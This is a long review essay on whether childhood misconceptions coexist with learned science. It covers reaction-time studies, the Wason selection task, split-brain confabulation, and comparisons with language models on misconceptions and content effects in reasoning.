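The statements share a verb and most of their nouns, so length and vocabulary can't explain much of any difference in how students respond to them. If science had overwritten the childhood theory, students should find the last two statements as easy as the first two. *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan* (Shtulman and Harrington, 2016) reports that students were slower and less accurate on statements where science and intuition conflict for 86% of the 50 concepts. Nearly every student showed the pattern. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect size was 0.91 for accuracy and 0.74 for speed.

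*Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011) reports an earlier version of the study, with 65 students, in more detail and gives results for each domain. Five of the domains show the range of results.

| Domain | Correct when intuition agrees | Correct when intuition conflicts | Extra time when it conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 0.60 seconds |
| Physiology | 94% | 71% | 0.52 seconds |
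| Astronomy | 83% | 66% | 0.24 seconds |
| Matter | 90% | 61% | 0.40 seconds |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 0.17 seconds |

A delay is interesting only if the student knows the science, and many of these students evidently didn't. On evolution, they scored slightly below chance. Shtulman and Valcarcel found that the delays mostly remained when they counted only correct answers, but some correct answers are guesses. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed, there would be as many lucky guesses as wrong answers. Lucky guesses would then make up about a third of the correct answers on fractions (26 out of 74) and nearly two-thirds of those on matter.

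A few of the statements are also debatable. The scoring counts "Fire is composed of matter" as false, but a flame contains hot gas and soot, so a student who thinks of that may hesitate for good scientific reasons.

### Professors under time pressure

Experts are a better test case because they know the answers. Shtulman and Harrington gave the same kind of test to 104 students and to 48 older adults with an average age of 65, including ten science professors. The older adults were as accurate as the students, but a conflict with intuition delayed their correct answers by 0.69 seconds, compared with 0.36 seconds for the students. Part of that difference is due to older adults responding more slowly in general. Relative to the time each group took on statements without a conflict, the delay was about 10% for the students and 16% for the older adults.

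The science professors made fewer mistakes. When intuition conflicted with science, their accuracy fell by 9 percentage points and their answers were delayed by 0.46 seconds, compared with 20 points and 0.72 seconds for older adults who weren't professors. Shtulman and Harrington rightly conclude that expertise doesn't remove the conflict. Their conclusion that scientists overcome it no faster than other people is less secure. The difference in delay was not statistically significant, but with only ten science professors the study could easily have missed a real one.

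In *Developmental “Roots” in Mature Biological Knowledge*, Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009) asked undergraduates and biology professors to decide quickly whether things were alive. The professors had less trouble than the students with living things, but they still found plants harder than animals. They had the same difficulties as the students with non-living things, such as rivers. Both patterns fit young children's tendency to think that whatever moves by itself is alive.

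Physical scientists are also more likely to accept misconceptions when hurried. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), Kelemen, Rottman and Seston asked scientists at leading American universities to judge explanations of natural phenomena, either at speed or with no time limit. Some explanations wrongly gave nature a purpose, for example that the sun makes light so that plants can photosynthesise. Under time pressure, the scientists accepted more of these, while remaining highly accurate on control statements. They accepted fewer than undergraduates and other people of their own age did, but no fewer than humanities scholars. Extended education therefore seems to help, but a career in science adds no measurable benefit.

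Experts in these studies often answered questions outside their speciality. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, point out that a string theorist may think about the origins of moss no more often than anyone else. A biologist who studies reactions inside cells may rarely have to consider whether a plant is alive.

Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues (2021), in *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics*, partly avoided this problem by testing 25 physicists on physics. Their accuracy fell from 96% when intuition agreed with science to 81% when it didn't, and they answered 0.64 seconds more slowly. On biology statements, accuracy fell from 90% to 76%, but the delay was only 0.27 seconds. If expertise gradually erased the old ideas, the delay should have been shorter in physics. The comparison is rough, though, because the physics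 and biology statements were not equivalent. The physicists also got almost a fifth of the conflicting physics statements wrong, which is odd because the language was simple enough for a twelve-year-old. Some of them may have disagreed with the wording.

### What brain scans add

The physicists answered these questions inside a scanner. When science and intuition conflicted, several areas at the front of the brain became more active, including the left inferior frontal gyrus. These areas often become active when people hold back a habitual response. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues therefore suggest that naive ideas probably never disappear, and that even people with doctorates have to suppress them.

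They also warn that this is a reverse inference, reasoning backwards from brain activity to a mental process. The same frontal areas help with attention and working memory, which people may use more when a statement takes longer to think through. The scans show that conflicting statements demand more mental work, but they are much weaker evidence about what that work consists of.

Comparing experts with novices provides limited evidence that misconceptions survive. *A Systematic Review of MRI Neuroimaging for Education Research* describes a study in which physics students (the experts) and novices looked at electric circuits, some of which reflected a common misconception. When judging those circuits, the experts showed more activity than the novices in brain areas linked to inhibition. We would expect this if novices accept the wrong circuits without conflict and experts have to resist them.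 But the experts had also noticed that the circuits were wrong, and noticing an error may activate these areas whether or not the misconception still appeals to them.

Conflict with intuition does not always delay people's answers. In *Neural Mechanisms of Inhibition in Scientific Reasoning*, it lowered participants' accuracy but slowed them significantly on only one of the two kinds of conflicting statements.

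### Does the delay require two theories?

People may be slow to accept that grass is alive simply because they rarely read the words together. Shtulman and Legare (2020), in *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations*, compared this explanation with the idea that a childhood theory survives. In their study, 134 students each judged 400 statements about life and matter. Among the students who saw each statement, all accepted "Crocodiles are alive", in an average of 0.75 seconds, 88% accepted "Grass is alive", in 0.82 seconds, and only 77% correctly rejected "Fire is alive", in 1.19 seconds.

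Shtulman and Legare measured association by counting how often the two words of a statement appeared in the same published documents. They measured the influence of the childhood theory by asking students whether each thing moves on its own, has goals and senses its surroundings, or, for statements about matter, whether people can see, feel and lift it. These ratings explained 35% of the variation in accuracy and 26% of the variation in speed, while word association explained 10% and 5%. They note that their word counts may have been a poor measure of association, but a gap this large makes it unlikely that association alone explains the results.

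The ratings don't show that students hold two theories, though. People take longer to confirm that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, but nobody concludes that they have kept a childhood theory in which penguins aren't birds, since a penguin is just an unusual bird. Students may likewise have a single concept of living things, with animals as its most typical members and grass as an unusual one. The ratings would then measure how typical each thing is, and they would predict speed and accuracy just as well.

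Another possibility is that people understand a statement in two senses and have to work out which one the experimenter wants. Air has no weight in the everyday sense, because nobody can feel it pressing on their hand, but it does have weight in the physicist's sense. A person could then have entirely consistent beliefs about air and experience conflict only in choosing a response.

Shtulman and Legare reply that scientists show the delay too, but scientists also speak everyday English. They have better evidence from Shtulman and Young, who gave 138 students a tutorial that explained the science and refuted common misconceptions. The students then answered more accurately but no faster. In another experiment, Shtulman and Young showed some students scientific pictures, such as force diagrams, between the statements, and showed others everyday pictures, such as barbells. The scientific pictures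 also improved accuracy but not speed. If students were slow only because they didn't know which sense of "weight" the test used, a tutorial that made this clear should have removed most of the delay.

People with Alzheimer's disease provide the strongest evidence that part of the childhood theory survives. With no time pressure, patients tended to judge that the sun and the wind were alive and that flowers and trees were not. Healthy people of the same age didn't. The patients did not have this trouble with physical reasoning tasks that made similar demands, so general confusion doesn't explain their errors. They may have lost the biology they learned at school and fallen back on the childhood theory. Alternatively, they may have arrived at the same mistake afresh, because the sun appears to move and trees appear to do nothing.

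Shtulman and Harrington compare intuitive theories to visual illusions, in which one line still looks longer than another even after the viewer has measured both and knows they are equal. Similarly, if the sun appears to move each time people watch it rise, they don't need to store a geocentric theory to have that impression.

The evidence fits the idea that beliefs are fragmented rather badly. Shtulman and Harrington argue that the conflict comes from whole theories, because it would be "a stretch" to call a scientist's beliefs fragmented. That assumes the point in question, since fragmentation is meant to apply to sensible people too. The delay is a bigger problem for fragmentation, because it suggests that both answers are active together. On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account, the two fragments should then merge, but physicists still hesitate after presumably meeting these conflicts thousands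 of times.

The childhood idea also has to guide action to count as a belief, and the experiments test only judgements. The two theories often lead to the same everyday behaviour. Someone who thinks coats produce heat and someone who thinks they only keep it in will both wear one in winter. A better test would be to give people ice cream and a winter coat, and ask them to keep the ice cream frozen. Anyone who hesitates to wrap the ice cream in the coat is acting on the childhood theory.

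### Larger models that repeated more mistakes

Language models learn from text in which people both repeat misconceptions and correct them. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles a lot causes arthritis. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people.

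Larger models generally did worse. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than a related model with 125 million. A model trained to predict text learns what people usually write after a question, and a larger model learns it better. If what people usually write is false, the larger model is more likely to repeat it. Lin, Hilton and Evans checked this by changing a few words in their questions to turn them into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these, so the problem was specific to popular falsehoods. The matched questions work much as Shtulman and Valcarcel's matched statements do. Small models also scored higher by giving vague or irrelevant answers, which are not false.

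Those models had no post-training of the kind that assistants now receive. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before post-training, but much better afterwards, at roughly 60% on a multiple-choice version. (That figure isn't comparable with GPT-3's 58%, which is for written answers.) So the larger model no longer did worse, and most of the improvement came from training in how to answer. This looks a little like a misconception that a person has learned to suppress, but a text predictor that repeats a popular mistake doesn't necessarily believe it, and post-training may only have taught the model that users want the truth.

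Later scores are hard to interpret because the questions and their reference answers have been online since 2021, so developers' training text may contain the test (known as contamination). A model trained on an explanation of why knuckle-cracking is harmless has in one sense learned something true, as a person would from reading it. But a high score is then weak evidence of how the model handles misconceptions that no benchmark has listed. New questions written after the model's training ended would be a fairer test.

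### Fifty myths about psychology

Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, gave four models 50 statements from a book of myths, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. The models had to answer "True" or "False" before explaining their answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 each accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o accepted 24%. The human acceptance rates, 63% and 51%, come from an earlier study of 150 psychology students. In another study, 829 people accepted 43%.

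The models' advantage over people seems real, though its size depends on which myths are tested. One of the listed myths is that psychiatric labels stigmatise people and cause harm, which is arguably true. The myths and their refutations had also been in print since 2009, so contamination is a concern here too. Koopman and Zuccon suggest that the models may have been trained on more text refuting the myths than supporting them.

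They then had the models write short passages for or against each myth. They put each passage in a new prompt that asked for help with the same statement "given the following information". After a passage against the myth, three models accepted none of the 50 and GPT-4o accepted 8%. After a passage in favour, Llama 3.3 accepted 65%, Gemini 51% and GPT-4o 41%. Llama 4 accepted only 4%, fewer than without any passage, though models gave more mixed answers after passages in favour.

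Koopman and Zuccon conclude that the models' parameters contain both points of view, whereas people typically have only one. The comparison is unfair because the students only had to say whether they believed each myth, not argue for it. A school debater can write persuasively for either side of a question without believing both. The models' later answers may also have followed the passage because the prompt included an instruction to use it. In both cases, as in role-play, the models may have voiced claims on request without believing them.

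The claim about people is half right, because they mostly *assert* one view, but more than one can influence how they reach it. An astronomer will always say that the Earth goes round the sun when asked, but if the coexistence studies are right, her answer takes a little longer because of an idea she rejected as a child. People can also keep using information they know has been retracted. The models in this study changed what they asserted after reading a single paragraph, which is a different and much larger effect than a half-second delay.

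### Signs of the same conflict in a model

A model without a chain of thought does about the same amount of calculation for every token, so it can't take longer over a question as a hesitating student does. Any extra work needed to overcome a tempting answer has to happen within that calculation, which passes through a series of layers. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025) tracked how strongly models favored one of two answers from layer to layer. On questions with an obvious but wrong answer, the models showed signs of favoring the wrong answer first and switching to the correct one in later layers. Adding measures of this process to the model's final output also improved predictions of how people handled the same questions.

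This closely parallels how a person's answer develops, and the rival explanation for the human delay applies here too. Someone who has to name the capital of Australia may think of Sydney before Canberra because Sydney is more famous. A model's early layers could rank Sydney above Canberra for a similar reason, even if the model stores no claim that Sydney is the capital. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could run Shtulman and Valcarcel's 200 statements through a model and see whether the switch occurs for "The Earth revolves around the sun" but not for "The moon revolves around the Earth". They would also have to control for how often the words occur together, as Shtulman and Legare did.

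It would be better evidence if a model that normally answers correctly returned to misconceptions under pressure, since people accept more false explanations when hurried. Researchers could forbid the model to reason, make it do arithmetic in the same answer, or phrase the question in a way that is rare in its training text. The errors would have to be the ones children make, and they would have to increase more on statements that conflict with intuition than on matched statements that agree with it, because a general fall in accuracy would only show that the task had become harder. Results from 2021 models can't settle this. Rewording TruthfulQA's questions made little difference to the models' truthfulness, but they often repeated popular misconceptions under normal conditions, so there were few left that could reappear.

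Even if a model relapsed in this way, the cause would probably differ from the cause in people. A child sees the sun cross the sky for years before learning about orbits, and keeps seeing it afterwards. A model's training text typically mixes the mistake with the correction, and the model has no experience of seeing the sun move. Koopman and Zuccon propose training a fully open model, such as OLMo 2, on chosen texts that support or refute myths. The experiment could also vary the order of the texts, training one copy on all the myths first and another on the same texts shuffled. If the first copy relapsed more easily, learning the mistake first would be part of the cause in models, as it may be in people.

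## Why does reasoning succeed on one subject and fail on another? The Wason selection task

Educated adults hesitate over statements that conflict with a childhood theory, but they usually reach the right answer. Almost everyone fails a logic puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966 when it is about letters and numbers, but most people solve it when it is about drinking in a bar. Some psychologists conclude that people reason differently about different subjects, which is closely related to the view that people store beliefs in separate compartments.

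### Four cards and four drinkers

Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. Someone claims that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards do you need to turn over to find out whether this is true of the four cards? (Readers who don't know the puzzle may want to choose before reading on.)

The answer is the E and the 7. Only a card with a vowel on one side and an odd number on the other would break the rule. The E might have an odd number on its back, and the 7 might have a vowel. The K can't break the rule, because the rule doesn't mention consonants. The 4 can't either, because the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant on its back.

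Most people choose the E, but many more add the 4 than the 7. Fewer than 10% choose exactly the right cards (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*). Even academic mathematicians solved such puzzles less than half the time in one study (cited in Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*).

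Richard Griggs and James Cox (1982) asked participants to imagine being police officers looking for under-age drinkers. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over the legal age. Each card has a person's drink on one side and their age on the other. Suppose the four cards show "beer", "cola", "25" and "16". The officer needs to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. About three-quarters of participants got this right, according to Nautilus. Psychologists call this a content effect, meaning that the subject of a problem affects how well people reason about it even though its logical form stays the same.

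### Why is the bar easier?

Perhaps people remember cases of under-age drinking and don't need to reason. If so, they should do badly with realistic rules they have never met. Early results fitted this prediction. Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* describes a 1972 study of British participants that used a postage rule for sealed and unsealed letters. Britain charged less for unsealed mail, and the researchers thought participants did better because they were familiar with this kind of rule. Griggs and Cox tried the postal rule on Americans and could not reproduce the benefit.

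However, people can also succeed with rules they have never seen before. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak (1985) proposed that people use a permission schema, general knowledge about rules of the form "to do this, you must first do that". If so, people should find any rule they recognise as a permission easy, even an unfamiliar one. When Cheng and Holyoak tested the rule that anyone taking "action A" must first satisfy "precondition P", about 60% of participants chose correctly, compared with about 20% for an ordinary card rule.

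Leda Cosmides (1989) proposed a narrower explanation, that people have an evolved mechanism for detecting cheats, who take a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. In one of her stories, a man must have a tattoo before he may eat cassava root, a scarce luxury. About three-quarters of participants correctly checked the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo. She then reversed the rule, so that any man with a tattoo eats cassava root. Most people still looked for untattooed cassava eaters, which was now logically wrong. So a familiar kind of subject can lead people away from logic as well as help them apply it.

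Cosmides's theory doesn't easily explain why people also reason well about some rules that nobody gains by breaking. One example is the rule that a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled. A nurse without gloves is in danger but hasn't cheated anyone. Permission schemas explain this result more easily. Cosmides and her colleagues later added a second mechanism, for reasoning about hazards, which fits the result but makes their general approach harder to refute.

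Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto (1995) argued that people mostly choose whichever cards seem relevant, without analysing the logic. They predicted that even a rule about letters and numbers would become easy if the story drew attention to the combination that breaks it. In one experiment, a machine had been printing the wrong letter on the backs of cards with a 6, and a man claimed to have fixed it. More than half of the participants chose the right cards, although the story involved no permission or cheating.

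A small change to the original rule provides evidence for the same conclusion. If the rule is that a card with a vowel does *not* have an even number, people still tend to choose the E and the 4, which are now correct. Psychologists call this matching bias, a tendency to choose the cards that the rule mentions and ignore the word "not".

### Is choosing the 4 a mistake?

Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater (1994) argued that people's usual choice of cards is often sensible. On their account, people treat the rule as a hypothesis about the world in general and choose the cards they are likely to learn the most from. Suppose 10% of the guests at a banquet ate oysters and 20% of all guests fell ill. A doctor thinks two possibilities are equally likely: either everyone who ate oysters fell ill, or the oysters made no difference. The doctor can ask one guest one question.

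| Guest | Question | Chance of "yes" if oysters always caused illness | Chance of "yes" if they made no difference | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ate oysters | Are you ill? | 100% | 20% | 0.61 bits |
| Is ill | Did you eat oysters? | 50% | 10% | 0.15 bits |
| Is well | Did you eat oysters? | 0% | 10% | 0.05 bits |
| Ate no oysters | Are you ill? | 11% | 20% | 0.01 bits |

The doctor starts with one bit of uncertainty, the amount in an even choice between two possibilities. The last column shows how much each question is expected to reduce it, which is one bit minus the uncertainty that would remain, averaged over the two answers. A healthy guest who ate oysters would refute the hypothesis, but such guests are so rare that the expected reduction from asking a sick guest is about three times as large as from asking a healthy one.

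The four guests correspond to the E, the 4, the 7 and the K, and people choose the cards in the same order. But this explanation requires both properties to be rare, and half of all numbers are even. If 5 letters in 26 are vowels, the 7 then provides 0.10 bits of information and the 4 only 0.03. Oaksford and Chater therefore have to assume that people apply a habit from everyday life to the cards. Their account also treats the four cards as a sample from many, although the puzzle is only about those four.

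They add that the police officer in the bar puzzle wants to catch offenders, not to learn whether a hypothesis is true. More generally, the two puzzles are hard to compare because participants judge whether a rule is true in the card puzzle, but take the rule for granted in the bar puzzle and look for who broke it. A 16-year-old with a beer has broken the law but hasn't shown that the law is false. The subject therefore can't explain all of the difference between 10% and 75%. A fair comparison would use the same question for both, for example by having participants inspect cards for breaches of a printing rule. The faulty machine version comes close to this, and participants' success on it suggests that the question matters a good deal.

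### Does the puzzle concern belief?

Unlike Lewis, who had conflicting information about which way was north, someone who forgets to check the 7 may have no conflicting information about the cards. They may well agree that a vowel on its back would refute the claim, but they haven't applied that knowledge. Their reasoning looks like a skill tied to its subject, as when someone can work out change in a shop but can't do the same sum on paper.

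Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) also mention, in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, that people who can correctly explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones still often mistake 798 for an odd number. They know the rule but sometimes misapply it when most of the digits are odd. They presumably don't have a second belief, stored separately, that 798 is odd.

Belief matters more directly in syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In an example from Lampinen and colleagues, the premises are that every student reads and that some readers write essays, and the conclusion is that some students write essays. The argument is invalid because the readers who write essays might all be non-students, but people often accept it. They are much less likely to accept it when "are professors" replaces "write essays". In one earlier experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with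 believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

Participants in these experiments are supposed to judge only whether the conclusion follows, but they can't keep their other beliefs from affecting their answers. This is some evidence against sealed compartments, because people who could easily set aside what they know about students would judge the logic more accurately.

### Content effects in earlier models

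Lampinen and colleagues tested whether language models have the same difficulty. They wrote new puzzles so that models could not repeat published answers. Twelve rules were realistic (e.g. skydivers must have a parachute), twelve were arbitrary (e.g. cards with a plural word must have a positive emotion), and twelve used invented words. They gave the puzzles to five models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and to 625 people, then to another 360 who could earn a bonus for correct answers. Everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six.

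People did badly even on the realistic rules. In the first group, the study's regression implies success rates of roughly 15% on a typical realistic rule and 6% on an arbitrary one. Only the slowest 15% of participants, who spent over 80 seconds on the puzzle, did better than chance on realistic rules, and even they were close to chance on the other rules. The models generally did better than people. All five did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, though for two the difference was not quite statistically significant.

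The overall scores depended heavily on the method for measuring which answers the models preferred. With a different method, the largest PaLM 2 model scored above 75% on all three kinds of rule. The advantage for realistic rules remained in every model that did better than chance, so it is more trustworthy than the scores.

Lampinen and colleagues also shuffled the realistic rules to produce absurd ones, such as that doctors must have a parachute. Models still did well above chance, and the PaLM 2 models did even better than on the originals. Memory of familiar cases can't explain this, since nobody writes about such a rule. But when the rule was that skydivers must have a wetsuit, performance was close to chance. A permission schema should work as well for wetsuits as for parachutes. The models' knowledge of skydiving seems to have interfered with their reasoning, as people's beliefs do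 with syllogisms.

On syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. On very simple problems, such as whether seas are smaller than puddles if puddles are bigger than seas, they were mostly right and believability had no significant effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible causes for the effects in models, which the experiments don't distinguish. Models may copy the mistakes people make in their writing, or they may learn to rely on what is usually true because this helps them predict text. The second cause is closer to what may happen in people, who also mostly reason about familiar and believable situations.

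These models answered without first reasoning at length. In the study's 2024 version, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, a written chain of thought sometimes improved strong models' answers on arbitrary and nonsense rules.

### Reasoning models on new puzzles

Abe and colleagues tested nine models released in 2024 and 2025 on 160 new puzzles. Half had rules about what people must or must not do, and half had arbitrary rules about cards. Models could choose any number of cards, and solved a puzzle only if they chose exactly the right ones. The table shows results for six of the nine models, as the share of puzzles each solved without worked examples.

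| Model | Reasons before answering | Rules about conduct | Rules about cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 99% | 60% |
| Qwen3 14B | Yes | 98% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | 68% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 78% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 63% | 53% |

The better reasoning models are nearly perfect on one kind of rule and far from perfect on the other. Part of this apparent content effect probably comes from the wording of the card puzzles. Wason's puzzle states that every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, but the sample prompt that Abe and colleagues print doesn't say what kind of thing is on the hidden side.

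This matters for one rule, which was that any card without a musical note has no word for a feeling on its other side. The cards showed a note, a percentage sign, "Sad" and "Fast". The official answer is to turn over the percentage sign and "Sad", but both gpt-oss models also turned over "Fast". "Fast" isn't a musical note either, so if "Happy" could be on the back, a careful reasoner has to turn it over.

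The larger gpt-oss model's other answers mostly fit this explanation. With card rules, it chose the first of the two correct cards every time and the second 95% of the time, so most of its errors were extra cards. It made these errors mainly on two of the four forms of rule, where the extra card is necessary if the hidden side could show anything. A third form fits less well, because all four cards would then be necessary and the model rarely chose them all. The model also rarely left out the 7, which is the typical human mistake. Its 30-point gap is therefore weak evidence that it reasons worse about cards than about conduct.

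The smaller gpt-oss model did make a human-like mistake, even with rules about conduct. It checked the card that could reveal a violation only 47.5% of the time when the rule used "must", compared with 92.5% when the rule used "must not". If a visitor must not enter the room, the card to check shows that the visitor is entering, which repeats the rule's wording. The tendency to choose cards that match the rule's wording is called matching bias, and people show the same pattern.

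### Does reasoning remove the effect of belief?

On other logic problems, the evidence differs between models told to reason and models trained to reason. According to *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), models told to reason step by step about syllogisms often write a plausible argument for the believable answer. Training a model to reason may work better. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models keep an earlier conclusion when new information undermines it. Nearly all did, but Qwen3 32B showed almost no such bias with its thinking mode on. The two results don't conflict, because they concern different biases on different tasks.

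Measurement also affects how large the problem looks. A 2026 competition used 960 syllogisms, balanced for validity and believability. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives its formula:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

If the content effect is measured in percentage points, a system with 95% accuracy and a one-point effect scores only 56. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) found a large content effect in a small Qwen model, but warned that the scoring formula can lower the scores of accurate systems because of what may be statistical noise.

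People and models can make similar mistakes on everyday problems. Studdiford and Lupyan gave short stories to 142 people and 46 models. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Many people and models wrongly chose "warmer". People did well when the story said the soup got colder and they had to work out where it was. A second group of people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, so the errors weren't just lapses of attention. Some readers may have assumed the story mentioned the stove for a reason, which would fit Sperber, Cara and Girotto's account.

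Inside the models, Studdiford and Lupyan found some units that responded to the structure of a problem and others that responded to its content. Interfering with these units showed that the content-sensitive ones were mainly responsible for the models' resemblance to people. This is good evidence about the models, but people could make the same errors through a different mechanism. Stronger models' answers also matched people's less closely. People averaged 71%, while GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek R1 scored 90%.

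### Telling a content effect from a memorised answer

A model might solve Wason's original puzzle because it has read the answer many times. Changing the letters and numbers doesn't fully rule this out, since the model may have memorised the recipe "check the first part of the rule and the opposite of the second". A content effect makes the abstract version harder than the bar version, but memorisation counteracts this by making the most famous abstract wording easier.

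Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, devised a control to distinguish repeating a memorised answer from being unable to reason. They took 97 famous puzzles and changed a few words to make each one trivial. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. The easy version has 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, so they can all become maroon if each purple one meets a yellow one. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 94% of the original puzzles but only 63% of the easy ones.

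That drop could mean the model was repeating the old solution, or that the new problem was hard for some other reason. Malek and colleagues therefore retold 64 of the easy puzzles in a new setting with the same logic. The chameleons became football fans who switch teams when they meet. This table gives the results for four of the nine models.

| Model | Famous puzzle | Easy version, similar wording | Easy version, new setting |
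|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models did better in the new setting, so at least some of their failures came from the resemblance to a famous puzzle. The strongest model on the easy versions, o3, improved by only about three puzzles. Factors other than fame can also make performance uneven. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina, 2026) reports that reasoning models' success still fluctuates strongly between versions of simple problems with the same structure and difficulty.

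The same control would work for Wason's cards. One could keep the E, K, 4 and 7 but change the rule to "A card with a vowel is *allowed* to have an even number." No card can break this rule, so the right answer is to turn over none. A model that has memorised the famous solution would still choose the E and the 7. Abe and colleagues left permissions out of their test because no card can violate one.

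The researcher would then ask about a rule that allows a visitor to enter a room when a lamp is on. If the model correctly checks no visitors but still turns over the E and the 7 in the card task, familiarity with the famous puzzle is probably causing the error. If it fails both tasks, it probably can't work out what a permission rules out. To test for a content effect, the researcher would compare the lamp rule with an equally unfamiliar card rule, state what is on both sides of every card, and ask the same question each time.

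## Do self-explanations report the causes of behaviour? Split-brain patients and language models

People can confidently explain their choices in the card puzzle and still be wrong about what caused those choices. In 1975, Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans asked people to write down why they chose each card. When the rule contained the word "not", most people chose the correct cards and explained that these might prove the rule false. When the rule didn't contain "not", the same people mostly chose wrong cards and explained that these might prove the rule true. Wason and Evans concluded that people had picked the cards the rule mentioned both times, then found reasons to fit those choices.

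Wason and Evans had to infer the real cause from the pattern of choices. With split-brain patients, experimenters can supply the cause and send it to the half of the brain that doesn't control speech.

### The claw and the snow

The corpus callosum is the main bundle of nerve fibres connecting the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons have sometimes cut it as a last resort in severe epilepsy, to stop seizures from spreading from one hemisphere to the other.

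Each hemisphere first receives what is on the opposite side of the point a person is looking at. To reach only one hemisphere, an experimenter asks the patient to stare at a dot and flashes a picture to one side of it, too briefly for the eyes to move. In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech and the right hand, while the right hemisphere controls the left hand. Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998) reports that patients could describe a picture flashed on the right. When a picture appeared on the left, they said they saw nothing, but could easily point to a similar object.

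In *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes the best-known trial, with a teenager called P.S. His left hemisphere saw a chicken's claw, shown on the right, and his right hemisphere saw a snow scene, shown on the left. Asked to choose matching pictures from a set in full view, he correctly picked a chicken with his right hand and a snow shovel with his left. When asked why, he said that the claw belonged to the chicken, and that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed."

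The snow scene had caused the patient to choose the shovel, but his left hemisphere, which produced the answer, had no information about the scene. It did have information about the claw, the chicken and his left hand on the shovel, and his explanation fits all three. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means filling a gap in information with a false account, without intending to deceive.

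### The interpreter

Gazzaniga proposed that everyone's left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that monitors a person's actions and moods and produces explanations for them. In a few patients whose right hemisphere could read, he flashed the word "walk" in the left visual field. A patient would get up to leave and, when asked where they were going, might say they were fetching a Coke. Another patient, V.P., watched a film in her left visual field in which a man pushed someone off a balcony and threw a fire bomb after him. She couldn't describe the film, but she felt nervous and said that Gazzaniga was scaring her for some reason.

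This broad claim about everyone rests on very few people. Gazzaniga estimates that at least a hundred people have had the operation, but researchers have studied fewer than a dozen of them intensively. He names only three in his examples, P.S., V.P. and J.W. These patients may also be unusual, because Gazzaniga wrote in Scientific American that most people's right hemispheres can't handle even rudimentary language.

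Gazzaniga also gives striking examples but no rates, so we can't tell how often patients said "I don't know", which would usually have been the accurate answer. He reports that they never explained a choice by mentioning their operation, although they all knew about it. But a "why" question invites a guess, and P.S. may have offered the most plausible link he could see between a shovel and a chicken. His explanation was hardly a belief unless he went on to reason from it and act on it.

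### How much gets across?

The interpreter experiments rest on the assumption that the speaking hemisphere doesn't know what the other one has seen. V.P.'s answers raise some doubt about this. She thought she had seen a white flash, and perhaps "red trees like in the fall", which is a reasonable description of a fire seen very dimly.

Yair Pinto and his colleagues challenged the textbook account more directly in *Split brain* (2017). They tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. Both patients could report, aloud or with either hand, that something had appeared anywhere in view, and they did much better than chance at reporting its location, orientation and identity. They still couldn't compare something on the left with something on the right. Pinto and his colleagues concluded that the operation splits perception without creating two conscious minds.

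In *Unifying control over the body* (2018), Volz, Hillyard and colleagues reply that one hemisphere can pass hints to the other through the body, for instance by tiny movements of the eyes or face. They call this cross-cueing. In an older experiment, a patient called L.B. could name digits from 2 to 9 flashed on his left, but he took longer for larger digits. He explained that he counted silently until a number "stood out". Pinto and colleagues did not publish reaction times for their patients' spoken answers, which might have revealed a similar strategy.

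Either hemisphere may also be able to guide either hand in simple tasks. When J.W. saw "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other, his left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it. He drew the word each hemisphere had seen, but never combined the two into the food.

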